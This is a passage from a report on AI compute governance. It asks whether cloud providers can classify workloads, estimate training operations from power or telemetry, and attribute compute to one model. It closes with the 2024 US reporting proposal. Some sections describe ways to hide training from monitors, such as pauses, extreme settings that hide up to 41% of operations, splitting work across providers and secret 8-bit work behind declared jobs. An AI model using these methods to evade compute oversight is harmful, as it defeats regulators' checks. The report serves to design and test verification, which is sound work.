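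Hiding the rhythm didn't slow the chips down, but the models learned less from each operation. In small-scale training, they needed 93–267% more compute to reach the same loss. If the same were true of large models, hiding the run would raise the imaginary developer's total to between 1.2 × 10^26 and 2.2 × 10^26 operations for an equally good model, which is over California's threshold.

The provider can't tell from the start date when training will end, but the developer has a planned end, and the provider can ask about it. Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers to declare what they intend to run, and Egan and Heim suggest watching for purchases that go beyond the stated project.

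If the declaration included a planned total, the provider could check it against how long the job runs. The imaginary job should finish on day 88 if it needs 6 × 10^25 operations and runs at 40% utilization. If it is still running on day 120, either its utilization has averaged 29% or less, or the total is higher than the developer declared. A provider with chip readings could check which is more likely. Without them, it could still ask the customer why the job has run past day 88.

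## Can a provider tell which operations went into one model?

Compute thresholds apply to a model, but a cloud bill covers everything a customer did with the chips. Even a provider that had counted every operation on a cluster would have to divide the count among the customer's jobs and leave out the work that wasn't training. It would also miss any work on the same model at other companies.

### One lease, three uses

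Heim and colleagues illustrate the problem with a set of chips that a customer could use for one training run, for several small ones, or for running a finished model. On the imaginary cluster of 20,000 H100s, the difference is large. In each case below, the customer pays for 42 million chip-hours and the chips perform 6 × 10^25 useful operations:

| Use of the lease | What the customer gets | Most training compute in any one model |
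|---|---|---|
| One large run | A model with 500 billion parameters | 6 × 10^25 |
| Sixty small runs | Sixty much smaller models | 10^24 |
| Serving users | 60 trillion tokens from a finished model with 500 billion parameters | None |

Only the large run produces a model above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

The last row isn't always "none". In the EU, the operations count if the text becomes private training data for another model, even though the chips do the same work either way. Likewise, an abandoned run counts only if the developer later builds on its parameters. Attribution therefore depends partly on what the developer does after a job has ended, which can't be determined by measuring the job.

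### Telling training from serving

A provider can at least try to identify what kind of work a customer is doing, which is called workload classification. The simplest version uses only the size of the order. Heim and colleagues point out that a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips on one fast network is more likely than others to be training a large model.

The way the chips work can also help a provider tell training from serving. In training, all the chips work on the same step, exchange results and start the next step, and they repeat this for weeks. The load is fairly constant, the traffic between chips follows a regular pattern, and little data enters or leaves the cluster. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, based on published measurements, a step takes about a second, and power drops by around 30% while the chips exchange results. In serving, the work depends on when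 users send requests, and the software adds and removes requests all the time, so there is no steady rhythm. Prompts and answers also keep passing between the cluster and the internet.

Data centre operators notice the difference between training and serving when they plan their power supply. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left only about 3% of power capacity to spare, because so many chips reached peak power at the same time, while serving left about 21%.

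*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers numerical precision (bits per number) an unreliable way to tell training from serving, since developers train large models with 8-bit numbers too. The number of operations a chip performs for each byte it loads from memory can also mislead. In one test of 286 settings for non-training jobs, about 35% fell within the range typical of training.

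A regular rhythm can make other work look like training. Kimpson and colleagues note that a company running a finished model on a large batch of stored documents may produce a similar cycle. Such a job may also have little outside traffic, because no users are waiting for answers.

### How to build and test a classifier

Researchers usually combine several weak signals by training a classifier, a program that learns categories from labelled examples. They run jobs whose type they know, record readings from the chips, and have the program find patterns in them. Then they test it on recordings that weren't used in training.

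The best-known early result is about 95% accuracy in classifying jobs on the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes 3,430 labelled jobs on NVIDIA V100s, a chip two generations older than the H100. The recordings contain seven readings per chip, including power, temperature and memory use. A classifier that saw only one minute of each job was correct up to 93% of the time. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) summarized each whole recording instead and reached 95%.

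Heim and colleagues cite this as evidence that workload classification is feasible, but it doesn't show that a classifier can tell training from serving. All the labelled jobs were training jobs, and the classifier's task was to identify the type of neural network, such as an image model or a language model. Only about a tenth of the jobs involved language models.

The test may also have been too easy. Many jobs used several chips, so the 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings. Weiss and colleagues split these recordings at random into training and test sets. A classifier could have been trained on one chip and tested on another in the same job, which was probably doing nearly the same thing.

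*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) describes 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop processor to the B200, a recent data centre chip. Of these runs, 867 trained models, 352 ran finished models, and 185 did other work such as rendering or mining cryptocurrency. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs.

Once a second, they recorded nine standard readings, including power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic to and from the chip. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. The classifier was a "random forest", which combines the votes of 400 decision trees. They used all the windows from a given run either to train the classifier or to test it, never both, which avoids the weakness of the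 MIT test.

| Measure, per 30-second window | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct answers overall | 98.2% |
| Training that the classifier recognized | 98.9% |
| Other work that it mistook for training | 3.1% |

The classifier could still have learned from other runs of the programs it was tested on. When Rahman and Tajdari kept every run of an ordinary program out of the training data, accuracy on that program averaged 97.6%. That figure is probably the better guide for a provider, because its customers bring programs it has never seen. Unfamiliar chips caused little trouble. When one chip model at a time was kept out of the training data, the classifier was right at least 99.4% of the time on ordinary jobs.

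These results are good, but they come from small jobs. The runs averaged just under three minutes, and none used more than eight chips in one machine. The researchers also list serving many users at once as a gap in their tests, and that is what a large cloud customer is most likely to be doing if it isn't training. Access to the readings is another obstacle, because they come from NVIDIA's driver, which the customer controls on a bare machine.

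A provider could avoid relying on the driver by measuring electric current from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier told training, serving and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for language models it hadn't learned from. The clearest sign of training was the parameter update, which keeps the memory busy while the arithmetic circuits do little. Every training recording contained at least one complete update, but a five-second recording of a large run with ten-second steps might contain none.

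If customers declare what they are running, the provider only has to check the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) sets up such a check on an H200 GPU, comparing the measured current with earlier recordings of permitted work.

### A thousand large customers

The usefulness of a classifier with 95% accuracy depends on how many customers are training large models. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers and 20 of them are training large models. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of customers in each group, it finds 19 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the other 980, so 72% of its alarms are false.

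| Customers training large models, out of 1,000 | Found / false alarms at 5% error | Found / false alarms at the 2026 study's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 190 / 40 | 198 / 24 |
| 20 | 19 / 49 | 20 / 30 |
| 5 | 5 / 50 | 5 / 30 |

In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 62% of the runs were training, so false alarms were a small share of all alarms. If only 20 of 1,000 customers were real cases, the same classifier would produce more false alarms than correct ones.

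The last column applies an error rate for 30-second windows to customers, which may be far too pessimistic. An 88-day lease contains about 250,000 such windows. If a single positive window led to a report, the provider would report everybody. If most windows had to be positive, random errors would cancel out, and the provider would report almost nobody wrongly. But some errors aren't random. A customer whose serving software happens to resemble training would look suspicious in window after window, however long the provider watched.

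The day-long test by Kimpson and colleagues, which combines many observations, raised false alarms at 3 of 2,000 simulated facilities that had no large training run. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 customers who had no such run would get one or two false alarms. The method is designed to keep the rate low however long the observation lasts, but this holds only if real customers' ordinary work resembles the simulated work.

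Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives a probability, so a provider can also require a higher probability before it acts, though it would then miss some training. How high to set the threshold depends on what the provider does after an alarm. Fifty false alarms are a nuisance if they only lead to phone calls, but the provider could lose customers if it reports each one to a government.

### Reinforcement learning looks like serving

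Classifiers treat training and serving as different activities, but reinforcement learning involves both, because the model generates attempts at a task much as it generates responses for users. None of the workloads that Rahman and Tajdari list is reinforcement learning for language models.

In reinforcement learning, writing the attempts often takes most of the time. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that it took 49% of each step for a model with 32 billion parameters, and 58% when the answers included longer reasoning. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts the share at 70–80% in typical jobs. In one job it examined, half of all chip time was spent waiting for the slowest machine to finish writing, so the job also lacked the steady load that usually marks training.

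What a classifier would see depends on how the developer arranges the work. *CTRL* (2026) describes three arrangements:

- **The same chips take turns.** The job would look like serving for a while, then like training, then like serving again.
- **Separate groups of chips write and learn.** One group would look like a training job, and the other like a service for users. *RollArt* (2025) describes a version in which the groups are separate clusters with different chip models, because writing text needs fast memory more than fast arithmetic.
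- **Every chip does both at once.** The two patterns would overlap. In a test on four H100s, this kept the chips active 96% of the time, compared with 83% for separate groups, so developers have a good reason to adopt it.

A provider that left out everything that looked like serving would miss about 5.6 million of the 7 million chip-hours in Beam's reinforcement learning, even though California and the EU would probably both count them.

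Network traffic might help a provider identify operations that went into the same model. During training, the chips that generate text need new parameters each time the model is updated, whereas an ordinary service can use the same parameters for weeks. A provider that saw frequent transfers from one group of chips to another could infer that both were training the same model. But if the groups were at two providers, neither would see the whole job.

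Ansari expects the problem to grow as training and serving become more alike, and warns that the distinction between them may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Heim and colleagues also expect the signals to change with new hardware and training methods, so providers would have to keep retraining their classifiers.

### From a job to a model

Even if a classifier correctly identifies every training job, the provider still doesn't know which jobs belong to the same model. Huawei's system for analysing network traffic found 19 separate jobs on one cluster, but two could have been stages in the training of one model, or one could have been a test the developer later discarded. Kimpson and colleagues also leave open how to tell which run a signal in the power supply belongs to, and how large that run is.

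Operations may be easier to attribute to one model when the training run is very large. If one job took up nearly all of a customer's chips for three months, most of the customer's operations during that time went into that job. Attribution is harder when a company trains several models on the same cluster while serving users, or when a model's training consists of many medium-sized jobs.

### Work at other providers

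A provider's records cover only its own machines. Developers often use several suppliers for ordinary business reasons. Heim and colleagues mention that Anthropic has worked with both Amazon and Google. Some customers rent through a reseller, whose name may be the only one on the bill. Others own chips, and no cloud provider has a record of what runs on them. Customers who want to avoid a threshold may also split or disguise their work.

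Heim and colleagues argue that it would be very difficult for a developer to stay below a threshold by splitting training among providers. They assume that the threshold is slightly above the compute used for the largest existing models, and that the next generation needs ten times as much. To stay below the threshold at each provider, the developer would need more than ten providers that could each supply nearly the threshold amount of compute, and few companies could do that in 2024.

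The argument is sound for a model at ten times the threshold, but a model at twice the threshold would need only three providers. The EU's threshold is now well below the largest models. Llama 3.1 405B exceeded it almost fourfold in 2024, so the number for a model of that size is four. (Meta trained it on its own clusters, so the number of cloud providers didn't matter anyway.)

The number of companies that can supply the computing also depends on the threshold. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 38,000 H100s at 34% utilization, and few companies can supply that many. Reaching 10^25 takes about 3,800, which many more companies can supply. Newer chips may allow still more companies to supply enough computing. At the same utilization, reaching 10^26 would take about 17,000 GB300s, though it would take about 45,000 at the 13% that Beam's pretraining achieved. The argument is therefore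 still fairly strong for models far above California's threshold, but weak for those just above the EU's.

### Pooling the records

Seferis and Fist propose that providers combine their records. The limits they place on single jobs and on computing speed work within one company, but the same procedure can add up a customer's jobs across all of them. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten providers can support the training of a frontier model.
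2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They check who their customers are.
4. They share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body, using identifiers in place of customers' names.
5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist think providers could put all this in place quickly, since they already collect most of the information. They consider the exact number of providers unimportant. Record sharing is only partly in place, and they think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate. Heim and colleagues add that competition law may restrict what rival companies can tell each other about their customers.

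The scheme depends on identity checks, because records from two providers can be added together only if both use the same identifier for the same customer. Each provider therefore has to know who really owns the account, but as of June 2026 American providers had no binding duty to check. Even with names hidden, the size of a large order may reveal who placed it, because so few companies rent 20,000 chips at a time.

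Seferis and Fist consider the ways a customer might split or disguise a run, and conclude that their procedure would catch all but one, which depends on training methods that nobody had shown to work at frontier scale. They conclude that detection is "likely feasible". Their support for this is entirely theoretical. They did not run the procedure on any provider's records, so they have no measured rates of detection or false alarms.

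Pooling providers' records would close a gap, but it wouldn't show which operations went into one model. A customer might train a model on 5,000 H100s for 88 days at one provider, then serve it to users from 5,000 H100s at another for twice as long. At the 16-bit peak, the combined records would be consistent with up to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which is over California's threshold. At 40% utilization, training the model would have taken only 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector would still have to find out which of the customer's jobs were training, just as a single provider would. The pool would also leave out chips that developers own, unless the rules treated those developers as providers too.

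### When the developer owns the cloud

Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover in-house computing, so that a company can't escape them by calling its own use "internal". But it is hard to rely on a provider to check a developer when both are the same firm, as with Google, which builds data centres for its own AI products. Other developers have close financial ties to their providers, and the paper's examples from 2024 are OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. Both sides gain when the developer makes rapid progress, so Heim and colleagues say they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting".

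A company that trains models in its own data centres can know exactly which operations went into each one, because it has the code, the settings and the training logs. An outside provider can see much less, but the company has more reason to lie. When regulators rely on the company's own records, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protections and direct inspections.

Independent providers also have a conflict of interest, though a weaker one. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $76 million for the imaginary run, and a provider that reports its customer to a regulator may lose the next contract to a competitor that asks fewer questions.

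## Can the total be measured from outside the job?

A cloud provider that can't read a customer's code can still observe how the code uses the hardware. Each operation uses energy to switch transistors and needs numbers from memory, and chips that train a model together have to exchange results. A job with more operations generally needs more energy, memory activity and network traffic, so measuring power draw, memory activity or traffic gives some indication of the total number of operations.

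None of these signals gives the total directly. Memory and network traffic depend heavily on the model's design and on how the developer spreads it over the chips. Power is the most promising signal because every operation uses energy, but the amount per operation varies.

### The energy cost of an operation

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured that cost on NVIDIA's A100. They describe a chip's power draw as

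power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is what the chip draws without doing any of the job's arithmetic. An idle A100 drew between 63 and 96 watts, depending largely on how recently it had been busy. Energy per operation depends on four things:

- **Number format.** The most expensive format took 13.5 times as much energy as the cheapest.
- **The numbers themselves.** Multiplying zeros switches few transistors. The most expensive values took 1.88 times as much energy as the cheapest in the same format.
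- **Where the data is.** Fetching numbers from further away added about 4% in these tests, though it would matter more for jobs that do little arithmetic on each number.
- **Voltage.** The researchers couldn't control it, but estimate a factor of about 1.5.

At the measured rates, one kilowatt-hour powers between 1.6 × 10^18 and 3.3 × 10^18 operations with 16-bit numbers. If the number format is unknown, the range is 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18.

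The wider range overstates the problem for AI training because its lower end comes from 32-bit arithmetic outside the Tensor Cores, and large training runs hardly use that arithmetic. With the values that took the least energy, a 16-bit operation used only 1.4 times as much energy as an 8-bit one.

### Two experiments on training jobs

In 2026, a researcher tested whether power could reveal the operations in jobs that are known to be training. The first experiment used an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer. The second used a machine with two V100s, the same older chips as in the MIT Supercloud. Both used the same kind of estimator:

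operations = (energy above idle − energy for moving data − other overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The researcher ran jobs with a known number of operations to find the constants, then applied the formula to other jobs. The true totals came from software that adds up the sizes of the matrix multiplications.

On the Jetson, 21 small language-model jobs kept the chip busy at least 80% of the time. The researcher calibrated the estimator on 14 of them and tested it on the other seven, repeating this with 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5%. But in 59% of the splits, at least one of the seven estimates was off by more than 10%.

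The V100 experiment added traffic between the two chips as a third signal, alongside power and memory activity. The jobs covered 88 combinations of settings, such as the model's width, its number of layers and the amount of text per step. The researcher ran each combination ten times and, as before, calibrated on two thirds of the jobs and tested on the rest.

| Estimator | Signals | Median error |
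|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | Power, memory activity, traffic between chips | 15.1% |
| Linear formula | Power, memory activity | 15.1% |
| Linear formula | Power | 12.9% |
| Small neural network | All three, plus duration and ratios between signals | 10.4% |

Power alone did better than the linear formulas with more signals. Using power alone would simplify measurement, because a power meter is easier to install than a device that intercepts traffic between chips. But the neural network used all the signals, so they may contain information that a linear formula can't extract.

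An error of 10% would be very good for a provider. The European Commission allows developers a margin three times as large, and the provider's billing ceiling for the imaginary run was five times the true total. But a median error of 10% means that half the jobs had larger errors, and the people running these jobs weren't trying to mislead anybody.

The researcher then tried five ways of fooling the V100 estimator, without tampering with the readings or using more than twice the normal chip-hours:

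- **Pausing the job** for six seconds at three points made the monitoring program record four jobs instead of one.
- **Very short pauses** after every step didn't fool it.
- **Lowering the chips' power limit** had no clear effect on the estimate.
- **An unusual number of attention heads** (parallel copies of the attention step) caused large errors at the extremes.
- **Much more text per step** also caused large errors, and was the most effective way to distort the estimate.

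The strongest attack raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single setting hid 41% of the operations. With 41% hidden, a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations would appear below California's threshold of 10^26. It is unclear whether a real model would learn properly with such extreme settings. The pauses are less worrying, because the four jobs still add up to the right total if the provider knows they belong together.

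One person designed both the estimator and the attacks, so an independent attacker might find other weaknesses.

### From two chips to twenty thousand

The Jetson jobs all used 32-bit numbers and the V100 jobs all used 16-bit numbers. The experiments therefore didn't vary number format on either type of hardware, although it was the largest source of variation that Kimpson and colleagues found and the one a provider is least likely to know.

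Both experiments also included only jobs that used the chips intensively. Large runs can be much less intensive, as Beam's pretraining was. An estimator calibrated on intensive jobs might overestimate the operations in such a run, because chips also draw power while they wait. Recomputation would have a similar effect, because the repeated operations also use energy.

Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of chips, so estimates are more accurate for larger clusters. Errors caused by an unusual model design don't cancel out, because every chip runs the same design. Differences between individual chips seem to be a smaller problem. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%.

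The reading also depends on where the meter is. The V100 readings came from sensors on the chips, which a provider may not be able to read on a bare machine. A meter on the building's power supply is easy to install but also measures cooling and other equipment. Baker and colleagues explain that measuring each chip separately would reduce this error but could mean redesigning servers to fit thousands of sensors.

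A provider could calibrate an estimator on its own cluster by running known jobs before a customer arrives. Those jobs would have to resemble the customer's in format, design and scale, but the provider usually knows only the scale. The V100 results make it plausible that power measurements can narrow the estimate when a customer honestly declares the format and design, but they don't establish an error rate for a cluster of 20,000 H100s.

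### How much can a dishonest operator hide?

Kimpson and colleagues consider an operator who declares some jobs and secretly runs others. An inspector knows how many operations the declared jobs took and in which format, and has a trustworthy record of total energy use. Any energy use beyond what the declared jobs would account for is suspicious.

The operator can cheat by running the declared jobs on numbers that need little energy. The inspector has to allow for more expensive numbers, so the operator can spend the difference on hidden 8-bit operations. Expressed as a share of what the chip could do at peak speed in the declared format, the most it could hide is the smaller of

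d × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

and

2 × (1 − d)

where d is the share of peak that the declared jobs use. The first limit is energy. A declared 16-bit operation costs between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a hidden 8-bit one costs as little as 0.51, and uncertainty about the overhead adds 0.26. The second limit is the time left on the chip, which counts double for 8-bit operations.

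The two limits meet when the declared jobs use 42% of peak. The operator could then hide up to 1.16 times the chip's entire 16-bit capacity. This figure is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes the best case for the operator in every respect at once. In a test, the researchers hid 41% of capacity behind declared jobs that used about 22%, and the total energy matched that of an honest run.

More knowledge reduces the figure considerably:

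| What the inspector knows or assumes, cumulatively | Most that could remain hidden, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and the declared operations and their format | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared jobs, from running them again | 34% |
| Hidden work consists of real language-model layers like those tested | 7.1% |
| The chip was never in its coldest idle state | 5.9% |

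The second row also requires knowing the chip's clock speed, and no method of checking that from outside is ready for use. Without that check, the figure stays at around 100%.

If the same shares applied to the imaginary cluster over 88 days, 41% would be 6.2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as the imaginary model needs, and 5.9% would be 8.9 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold. But the measurements come from individual A100s. Kimpson and colleagues leave open how to extend the calculation to a whole facility, where an operator can also choose how to divide work among the chips.

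### Testing chips with puzzles

If an inspector can't trust the chip's readings or install their own meter, they can send the chip a task and time the answer. A chip that is busy with something else should take longer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tests four kinds of task based on this principle.

Three of the tasks are calculations: a search that many small circuits can share, a chain of steps that must run in order, and large matrix multiplications for the Tensor Cores. On an H100, the matrix task took 2.3 seconds on average when the chip was otherwise idle, 3.0 seconds alongside a small language model, and 4.7 seconds alongside one with 72 billion parameters.

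The delay isn't a reliable measure of the other job's size. On a T4, a smaller and older chip, the chain of steps took 9.3 seconds alongside a model that used 9 gigabytes of memory, but 6.0 seconds alongside one that used 12. The models put different loads on the circuits the puzzle uses.

The fourth task tests memory. The inspector fills 60 of an H100's 96 gigabytes with random data and asks questions about it at unpredictable times. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, the answer arrives more than a third of a second late.

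The three calculations use extra power and slow down the customer's work if they run continuously. The memory test has almost no effect on speed but takes up most of the memory, which would be a serious problem for anyone training a large model.

These tests show that a chip is busy, or that its memory is full, at the moment of the test, but they don't count its operations. The study also gives no rates of false alarms or missed cases, and the competing jobs in its tests ran finished models instead of training new ones. The puzzles add little for a cloud provider, which can already see that a rented cluster is busy. They could be more useful to an inspector who has no other access to the hardware.

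### Checking a declared total

Checking a declared total is easier than working one out from scratch. Baker and colleagues propose having the developer declare all its jobs, then comparing the declarations with physical evidence of how much the chips worked. They designed the proposal for treaties between rival states, so they assume little trust. They describe three ways to make the comparison.

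**Chip-hours.** The inspector divides the declared operations by the chips' peak speed and a realistic utilization, then compares the result with the hours the chips were active. The imaginary developer declares 6 × 10^25 operations. At an assumed 50% utilization, these would take 34 million chip-hours, but the developer used 42 million. The extra 8 million look suspicious, even though the only reason for them is that the developer achieved 40% utilization. If the inspector assumes 40% instead, a developer that secretly achieves 50% can use the 8 million spare chip-hours for another 1.5 × 10^25 undeclared operations.

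**Hardware operations.** The inspector uses power consumption to estimate how many operations the chips executed, then compares that with the number the declared model needs. Recomputation complicates this comparison because it can add 2 × 10^25 operations to the imaginary run. If the inspector allows for these extra operations, a developer that doesn't recompute could hide the same number. Baker and colleagues suggest capping the permitted ratio of executed to needed operations. Banning recomputation would be the strictest cap, but it would make training much less efficient.

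**Physical signatures.** The inspector checks whether the chips' power use or traffic matches what the declared jobs should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports that, in a November 2026 test on one H200, such a check caught all 188 periods of training hidden between declared jobs. The check can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector records what permitted work looks like. Even when it works, it identifies the kind of work but doesn't count operations.

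All three comparisons depend on the declaration being true. A developer could exaggerate a harmless job to explain hours that it spent on a hidden one. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do this and a remedy for each. If the developer claims to have run the same job more often than it did, the inspector can look for near-duplicates and require them to be rare. If the declared code contains calculations that don't affect the result and never ran, the inspector can search the code for them. This is probably the hardest of the three checks. If the developer got a declared model's answers by a method that takes less computation, the inspector can ask for the intermediate results as well.

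### Running samples again

An inspector can test whether a declared training job happened by repeating parts of it. The developer hands over its code, its data and the checkpoints it saved during training. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, runs the declared training from the first and checks whether the result is close to the second. The inspector can also use the code and data to calculate the number of operations in the declared job directly from the model, without estimating utilization.

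Repeating 1% of the imaginary run would take about 420,000 chip-hours, or roughly $760,000 at $1.80 an hour. The inspector would also need similar chips, because the same program can give slightly different results on different hardware. The work would have to run on a secure cluster that both sides trust, since the developer would be handing over its most valuable secrets.

A developer could still defeat this method by submitting "training" code that copies the expected parameters out of the data. Defences include a random starting point that the inspector can verify, a random order for the training data, and a test of whether each checkpoint has memorised the text it was just trained on. Random ordering is a weaker defence for reinforcement learning because the model produces its own data during training. Baker and colleagues note that researchers have done only limited testing of these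 defences.

An independent record of the cluster's traffic would make a false history harder to construct. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that could collect such a record, but so far the design is only schematic.

### Counters and signed reports

A counter on the chip could avoid most of this estimation. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations and memory accesses, but NVIDIA designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's firmware may be able to manipulate them. Reading detailed counters can also slow a job greatly. Rahman and Tajdari cite an earlier system whose profiling tool added 1,200–5,300% to a job's running time. With that overhead, an 88-day run would take at least three years.

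*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a separate, tamper-resistant processor placed between each AI chip and the network. The processor would list how many operations each chip in the cluster had contributed to the data it held, and attach that list to everything it sent.

The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, B's total would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate entries for A and B, the total is the correct 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes.

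At the end, the processor would sign a certificate stating the number of operations used to produce the finished model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) compares the lists to receipts, which an inspector could trace back to the model's random starting parameters. The model's count would carry over from one job to the next, so it would also address the problem of attribution.

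A developer could try to reset the count by exporting a checkpoint and loading it again as "new" data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either an auditor's approval or a waiting period before a developer loads large amounts of data. They calculate that with a limit of 10^26 operations per job and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 operations in stages would take at least 30 months.

The design has a major gap because it assumes that the processor already has a count of the operations its own chip has performed. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from performance counters, the chip's instructions or its power use, but each method has difficulties. The figure on the certificate could also differ from the legal total. Petrie and Aarne note that the count may miss failed attempts to generate synthetic data if the chip never sends them on, whereas the EU counts the compute used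 to generate discarded samples of private synthetic data.

Signed reports from existing hardware could come sooner. In a trusted execution environment, the processors can sign a record of the software and data that a job loads. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures and calculate the number of operations from the model. But a developer can also run jobs outside this environment, which leave no signed record. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* cites low-cost attacks on confidential computing as another reason for caution.

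### Error, cost and trust

| Method | What it reveals | Known error | Main cost | Whom the regulator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from power | Operations executed | Median 10–15% on two V100s, up to 41% in the worst attack | Meters and calibration jobs | Whoever controls the meters |
| Energy check on declared jobs | Room for hidden jobs | 6–116% of capacity on an A100 | Meters, and re-running jobs for the better figures | Whoever controls the meters and confirms the declared jobs |
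| Puzzles | Whether a chip is busy | No error rates | Power and speed, or memory | Nobody at the site, in principle |
| Re-running samples | Whether a declared job took place | Unknown against a determined cheat | A share of the original computing | Whoever runs the secure cluster |
| Signed reports | Software and data behind a job | Small if the logs are complete | Protected hardware and an auditor | The chip maker and the auditor |
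| Trusted counters | Operations behind a model | Unknown, because nobody has built them | New hardware and years of work | Whoever designs and makes the counters |

The most informative methods are also the furthest from use. Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, followed by four more years before enough chips have it. Petrie and Aarne think a device that replaces a server's network card could be ready sooner. Baker and colleagues say their own proposals still need many things, including suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures, secure clusters and reliable tests for deceptive code.

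A regulator could start with less verification for companies in its own jurisdiction than rival states would need between themselves. It can demand documents and punish false statements, which rival states can't easily do to each other. Re-running samples seems the most practical of these methods for checking a domestic developer's count, because it works with today's chips and with files the developer normally keeps. However, it needs the developer's cooperation, and the cloud provider can contribute only the number of chip-hours that the declared jobs should add up to.

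## What can providers be required to report?

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers send it an estimate of how many operations certain foreign customers' training runs would take. A provider can't get that number from its billing records, so it would have had to ask the customer or guess. The industry objected, and by mid-2026 providers were still not required to send such estimates.

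### The 2024 proposal

The draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The bureau wrote it to carry out two presidential orders.

President Trump signed the first order in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers. Under the draft rule, providers would have collected their customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and verified the identity of foreign customers. If a customer was a company, the provider would also have had to identify its "beneficial owners", meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. Foreign resellers would have had to do the same for their own customers.

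The AI reporting requirement came from the second order, Executive Order 14110. A provider would have had to report any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The bureau planned to publish the technical definition of such a model later, and mentioned a threshold for pretraining compute as one possibility.

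The provider had to report only if it had "knowledge" of such a transaction, but the bureau defined knowledge broadly. It included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, and a regulator could infer this awareness if the provider had deliberately avoided the facts. US export rules use a similar definition. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that those rules require a seller to ask questions when it sees a warning sign and forbid it to "self-blind", for example by having its sales staff discourage customers from discussing their plans. It is less clear how a ban on self-blinding would apply to AWS, which says it has locked its own staff out of customers' machines for security.

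A provider could also acquire knowledge after signing a contract. In one of the bureau's examples, a provider agrees to train a model that falls outside the rule, but changes during training give the provider reason to believe the model will qualify. It then has 15 days to report.

The report had to include facts about the customer and about the training run, and a provider holds only some of them:

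| Item in the report | Where a provider could get it |
|---|---|
| Customer's name, owners, address and payment details | Its own records, after verification |
| IP addresses and times of access | Its own logs |
| Main chip model | Its own records |
| Expected start and end of training | The customer, since the lease only sets limits |
| Estimated number of operations | The customer, or a ceiling from billing records |
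| How the customer protects the model's parameters, and any serious breaches in the past four years | The customer |

Suppose the imaginary developer were foreign and the bureau had set the threshold at 10^26 operations. A 90-day lease of 20,000 H100s has an 8-bit ceiling of 3.1 × 10^26, so the deal "could result" in a covered model, even though the developer plans to use only 6 × 10^25 operations. The maximum civil penalty was the higher of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction. At $1.80 per chip-hour, the maximum for this lease would be about $155 million. Willful violations could also lead to up to 20 years in prison. A cautious provider would probably have reported every large foreign lease.

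In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the basis for the AI reports. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI rules, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

### Could providers have complied?

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) told the bureau that a provider normally sees only the "amount of compute capacity and type of infrastructure" a customer is using. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, pointed out that providers generally don't know about security incidents inside a customer's systems. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents mostly small and medium-sized companies, said a provider's staff probably couldn't judge someone else's AI model even if they could see it.

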